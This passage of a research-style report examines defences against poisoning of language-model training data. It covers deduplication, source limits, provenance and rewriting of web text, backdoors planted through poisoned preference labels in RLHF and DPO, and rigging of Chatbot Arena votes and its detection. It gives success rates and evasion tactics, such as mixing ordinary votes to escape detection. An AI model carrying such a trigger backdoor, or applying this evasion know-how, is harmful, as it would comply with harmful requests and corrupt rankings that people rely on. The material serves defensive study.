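Deduplication works only against attackers who repeat themselves. The blogger's tarpit served the same few pages at many addresses, so Common Crawl's 179 captures of it contained only 55 different documents. Nepenthes and Poison Fountain generate new text for each address or request, and removing duplicates would have eliminated only 16 of their 525 captures. In the comment simulation, filtering out duplicate documents made no difference to survival, because pages that share a planted comment are otherwise different. A filter that looks for repeated passages within pages would be harder to evade, at least for an attacker who reused the same wording.

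A limit on the number of pages from any one source would do more against tarpits. If Common Crawl had kept at most ten documents from each of the three disclosed sites, it would have stored no more than 30 instead of 564. The limit would not stop poisoned comments, which an attacker can scatter over thousands of unrelated sites. Poison Fountain also encourages many website owners to serve its output from their own addresses, but the one independent deployment that the researchers checked had no record in Common Crawl. None of these studies trained a model with and without a limit per source, so it is unknown how much useful text the limit would remove.

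Provenance records, which track where each piece of text came from, could help in more cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest using online communities' posts about poisoning tools as a warning list, noting that all three captured sites came from such posts. But they had searched for sites mainly through those posts, so the list would look complete even if it missed many sites. No post in their data disclosed the two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which held almost eight times as many documents as the three on the list.

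Graf and colleagues also propose recording the origin of each part of a page. Extraction software could separate comments from the main text, and a developer could then drop them, filter them more strictly or give them less weight. A repeat rate of 0.1 for comments, for example, would multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs by ten, from 190,000 to 1.9 million. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as suspect. They tested none of these ideas. Dropping all comments would also discard real discussion, some of it valuable. DCLM's classifier learned to recognize good text partly from answers posted on Reddit.

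Text from a trusted website isn't necessarily safe either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which most developers would rank among the best sources. Provenance records would still let a developer who discovers an attack find and remove everything else from the same source before the next training run.

### Rewriting and checking the text

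Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which can accidentally destroy poison. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had a model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| What the researchers looked for after rewriting | Share of documents that still had it |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
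| Word-for-word repetition of earlier text | 1.0% |
| A trigger string attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The content of the harmful answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the unnatural strings but left about two thirds of the fluent claims. Because it preserves meaning, it is least effective against fluent claims, which quality filters are also worst at catching. It could even move a surviving false claim into a higher quality tier, since rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their quality scores in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment. Nobody has reported testing rewriting on the file-path trigger, which might survive because an ordinary file path needs little rewriting.

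Rewriting fine-tuning data has given useful but incomplete protection against poisoning. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested five known backdoor attacks on four models. The attacks succeeded 74.6 percent of the time with no defence, 41.0 percent after plain paraphrasing and 30.7 percent when the rewriter also had similar harmless examples. In one timing test, this last method lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Rewriting a pretraining corpus would take far more computation, because a language model would have to regenerate nearly all of its trillions of tokens. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning attack that survived 11 defences, including a paraphrase of every answer. But the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, which a web attacker would struggle to raise.

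The remaining option is to check whether the text is correct. Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying facts, testing how programs behave and confirming that the functions they call exist. This is more practical for code, which a computer can run, than for prose. In this study, language models were not yet a reliable substitute for human checkers. Six of them judged the Poison Fountain samples by the same criteria as the researchers, and their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 among the people themselves.

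Hu and colleagues doubt that any data filter can be complete enough, and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue the malicious command, and a monitor can block it then. This doesn't help when a model has learned a false fact from a well-written page, because there is no malicious command to block.

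## Manipulated votes and preference labels

A rater's label often goes straight into the preference data, whereas a poisoned web page has to get past several filters. A hostile rater can do harm just by choosing the worse of two responses, and a careless rater can do the same by accident. The damage depends on how many labels these raters supply and how much of the effect remains after training.

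### How poisoned comparisons affect a reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a hostile rater who prefers the more harmful response whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger. They altered part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had chosen the less harmful response. They trained reward models on the altered set and used those to train chat models. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer response higher, and whether the resulting chat model had the backdoor.

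| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts to 42.5 percent. Corrupting the chat model took much more poisoned data, about 5 percent, or 3 percent when the researchers ran reinforcement learning for two passes or poisoned only prompts about one topic.

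One likely reason is that the attacker labels a fixed set of responses, while during reinforcement learning the reward model scores responses that the chat model generates. If the chat model hardly ever generates harmful responses, a corrupted reward model has few of them to reward.

Rando and Tramèr considered a rate of 5 percent probably impractical, but that depends on how many raters there are. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, so if they had shared the labelling equally, two of them would have supplied 5 percent of it.

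Ordinary checks would probably have missed the attack. The reward model's accuracy on normal prompts hardly changed, and harmful prompts don't stand out in a dataset meant to contain them. The same person wrote each prompt and labelled the responses, so there was no second label to compare. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these jobs to different people. *Users as Annotators* grades unvetted users by their choices between two models with a known gap in quality. A general reliability test like this might not help much, because a rater who is hostile only when the trigger appears would look reliable.

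Other early attacks had different aims. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, in which a hostile rater flips labels so that the final model writes unusually long responses after a trigger word. Ordinary raters also tend to favour length, so some of those labels could pass for honest ones. *SAFER* (2025) cites Best-of-Venom, an attack from 2024, as evidence that small changes to preference labels can bias a reward model. It also cites an attack that flipped only 0.3 percent of labels and got past conventional defences. Rando and Tramèr's experiments suggest that results for reward models are a poor guide to how a chat model would behave.

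### What reaches the final model

Rando and Tramèr used PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model, so a poisoned comparison affects the language model directly. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested both PPO and DPO on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset.

The models first learned from example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained a trigger. Subsequent preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, brought that rate close to zero.

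When only the comparisons were poisoned, DPO was much more vulnerable than PPO. With DPO, the smallest model complied 92.8 percent of the time at a poison rate of 1.5 percent, and every time at 2 percent. With PPO, even 5 percent had almost no effect. Rando and Tramèr's attack had worked at that rate, but they had also poisoned the example answers. They reported that the attack didn't depend on poisoning the answers. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that doing so may have helped, although the models and triggers also differed.

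Poisoning both stages was more effective than poisoning either alone. With DPO, poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusals and 1 percent of the comparisons gave a success rate of 100 percent. With PPO, the combination worked on larger models but not on the smallest, although the paper contradicts this by labeling one chart of successful combinations with the smallest model's name. A developer who tested each dataset separately could find both harmless and still train a compromised model.

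A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned. A Qwen model gave the attacker's preferred response a higher probability than the alternative in 99.6 percent of cases, up from 1.3 percent. It produced such responses less often when writing its own answers to new prompts. This may be because DPO only has to make one response more likely relative to another, so both can remain unlikely.

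Sanderson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, such as those given by checking a final answer, has no preference labels to poison. This protects training on mathematics better than training on tone or tact, for which nobody has such a rule.

### Careless votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models using votes from visitors, who, unlike paid raters, are not known to the developer. A visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and ranks the language models by the resulting scores. Researchers have also used the votes to train reward models, so bad votes can affect training as well as the ranking.

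Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, estimated how visitors who vote without caring affect model rankings. They took 55,000 real votes on 64 models, replaced some with random votes and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10 percent random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

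These changes in rank look like chance, because random votes weaken the signal without favouring any particular model. The model that rose five places had fallen two when only 5 percent of votes were random, and the three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data. The Arena had collected about 2 million votes by October 2024, so the same share of careless votes would probably have changed its full ranking less. The actual share of careless votes is unknown.

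Hostile votes all shift the ranking in the same direction. Each of the three models rose by at least four places when 10 percent of the votes favoured it.

### Two simulations of rigging

Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the full ranking. Both worked offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. The responses were anonymous, but both teams found that software could usually identify which model had written a response.

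*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities working with the Arena's developers, found that moving a top-five model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, while raising the last-placed model by four places took only 381, partly because low-ranked models had fewer honest votes to outweigh.

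The attacker would have to enter far more prompts than that, because the site chooses which models to compare. Moving the promoted model from fifth to first took about 206,000 prompts, since it appeared in only about one comparison in 65.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that counting only votes on the promoted model understates the risk of manipulation. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the promoted model's rank. In an idealised test with 20,000 new votes, manipulating only comparisons that included the promoted model raised it by about four places on average, while manipulating other comparisons as well raised it by about ten. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

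In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated prompts to the live Chatbot Arena site and submitted votes despite its bot checks. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the results. The site's developers later said that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### One odd vote and a long record

A single vote is very weak evidence of bad faith. An honest visitor may choose the lower-ranked model because they like shorter answers. Suppose honest visitors choose the higher-ranked model 75 percent of the time and careless visitors choose at random. Honest visitors then choose the lower-ranked model 25 percent of the time and careless visitors 50 percent of the time, so one vote for the lower-ranked model only doubles the odds that a visitor is careless.

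Asking a second person wouldn't settle whether a vote is reliable. Zhao and colleagues had four committed students rate responses to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. The students' agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The difference is easier to detect over many votes. In 40 comparisons, the careless visitor chooses the higher-ranked model about 20 times and an honest visitor about 30 times. Only about one in 1,700 honest visitors would choose it 20 times or fewer. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the models, because people who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

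This method still can't distinguish carelessness from a consistent but unusual taste. It also needs a voting history for each account. If the same 40 votes come from 40 accounts, each account has one vote and none looks suspicious. The method also works only if most past votes were honest, since otherwise an honest voter would look abnormal.

### What the defences caught

The Google-led study turned this idea into a formal test. The test computes how probable a user's votes would be for a normal voter, then compares the result with simulated voting records of honest users. It flags the user if fewer than 1 percent of those records are as improbable. This threshold also flags about 1 percent of honest users, which would be about 10,000 people on a site with a million honest voters.

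Min and colleagues tried a similar test and two other defences.

| Defence | What it achieved | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who repeat the same vote many times | Removed 80 percent of the gain from one simple attack | Attackers who varied their votes |
| Compare a user's record with normal voting | Detected users who voted at random on other models | Users whose other votes followed the public ranking |
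| Drop votes that contradict strong past win rates | Reduced one attack's gain from ten places to six as the filter tightened | The other six places |

The test of a user's record became much less effective when attackers mixed in ordinary votes. When these made up about 20 percent of an attacker's votes, the detection rate fell to 20 percent, while the attack kept more than 85 percent of its effect. Another of Min and colleagues' attacks was hard to detect even without this change.

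*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found the same weakness and tested a countermeasure in which the site adds random errors to the ratings it publishes. An attacker whose votes follow those ratings will reproduce the errors, which can expose the attacker. Larger errors improved detection but made the public ranking less accurate.

Dropping improbable votes exaggerates whatever differences the past ratings contain, including any that earlier rigging created. The strictest filter discarded a vote for the lower-rated model whenever past ratings gave the other model more than a 70 percent chance of winning. If honest visitors prefer model A to model B 75 percent of the time, this filter removes every vote for B, and A appears to win every comparison.

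A leaderboard can impose rate limits without judging whether individual votes are genuine. If each account could enter only 100 prompts, moving a model from fifth to first would take about 2,060 accounts. Requiring a login tied to a phone number or email address makes each account more expensive. The Google-led study analysed these costs but did not test the limits against real attackers, and it acknowledged that a wealthy attacker could hire people to vote.

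Arena's public rules don't show which of these defences it uses now. In January 2025 the site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and was adding a login system. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since superseded, listed attacks using many fake accounts as a concern and described plans for further statistical defences. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated on 30 April, doesn't mention vote filtering, rate limits or logins. It says that the ranking code is public, that Arena releases a fraction of its data, and that a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the ranking.

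The rating of a model with so few votes would be easy to manipulate. If the model had won half of 1,000 comparisons against equally strong opponents, 100 dishonest votes in its favor would raise its rating by about 32 points on the usual chess-style scale. The same 100 votes would raise the rating of a model with 50,000 votes by less than one point. On this scale, a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times out of eleven.

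### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Filters act after bad votes arrive, while peer prediction tries to prevent them. It pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's, so that honest effort is rewarded without an answer key. The original mechanism required the designer to know in advance how raters' answers were correlated. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that designers can avoid this requirement by asking raters for information about the correlation, such as predictions of other people's answers. Another approach, which Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced in 2013, is to give each rater several tasks and ask only for answers.

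Suppose Ella and Finn each compare pairs of responses, and the better response is listed first half of the time. If they both read carefully, each picks the better response 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, so they agree on 68 percent of shared comparisons ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). Ella's answer to one comparison matches Finn's answer to a different one half the time by chance. The developer pays each of them a dollar when they agree on a shared comparison and takes back a dollar when their answers to different comparisons match.

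| What both raters do | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement on different ones | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 68% | 50% | 18 cents |
| Choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the first response | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer response | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

If the developer paid a dollar for plain agreement, both raters would earn a full dollar by always choosing the first response and only 68 cents by reading carefully. Subtracting chance agreement removes that reward. Always choosing the first response is still an equilibrium, because neither rater can gain by changing alone. If Finn does it, Ella earns nothing on average whether she reads or not. But both would earn more if they both read, as long as the effort costs each of them less than 18 cents.

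*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder and colleagues, 2016) describes a mechanism that extends this result to questions with more than two answers. In theory, no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and honest reporting pays strictly more than any strategy that ignores the task. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that two raters and two tasks are enough, but the designer must know which answers tend to occur together. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that learns this from many tasks.

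Peer prediction discourages empty answers, but it can reward a shared shortcut. In the last row of the table, longer responses are listed first half the time, and two raters who always choose the longer response earn nearly three times as much as two careful readers. The theoretical guarantees exclude this case by assuming that raters have no easier signal to coordinate on. Raters who copy each other would also be overpaid, just as the agreement formula overrated them.

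### Peer prediction for preferences

Comparisons need a different design because they aren't interchangeable tasks. Someone who prefers response A to B, and B to C, will probably also prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment on this pattern. A rater who reports that A beats B gains a dollar if a second rater prefers C to B, and loses a dollar if a third prefers C to A. The gain and loss swap if the rater reports that B beats A.

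If A seems better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. If those chances are 60 and 40 percent, the honest report earns 20 cents on average and the opposite report loses 20 cents. If the other raters answer without looking at the responses, the bonus and penalty cancel on average. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more, although the one in which everyone reverses their answers pays the same.

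Chen and colleagues tested the formula on existing preference data, in which 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75 percent would have received a positive payment for their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The researchers included only people of similar backgrounds who took more than five minutes, so that the data would fit their assumptions better. Nobody was actually paid by the formula, so the test doesn't show whether the payments would make people more careful.

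Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, found that rewarding raters simply for agreeing can produce honest rankings under certain conditions. Such rewards usually encourage people to hide minority views. A reviewer who expects colleagues to accept nearly every paper, for example, may mark a weak one as acceptable. But if raters have no reason to favour any item before they look, a rater who prefers A to B should expect another rater to agree more often than not. Honest reporting is then the best strategy, as long as the others are honest. Showing each rater the responses in a different order would stop raters from securing agreement by all choosing the first one, but they could still all choose the longer one.

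That paper used simulated data and the sushi rankings. Both papers name human feedback for language models as an application, but neither tested its payments on people comparing models' responses. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of people, scoring a model's answer by how well it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes paying human raters based on checks of their consistency, as an alternative to checks by experts.

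Differences in taste are a harder problem for peer prediction. *Carrot and Stick* gives the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology and others something stable and cheap. If the formula scores a buyer from the first group against two from the second, that buyer may earn more by misreporting. The payment would then turn honest disagreement into false consensus before any weighting began.
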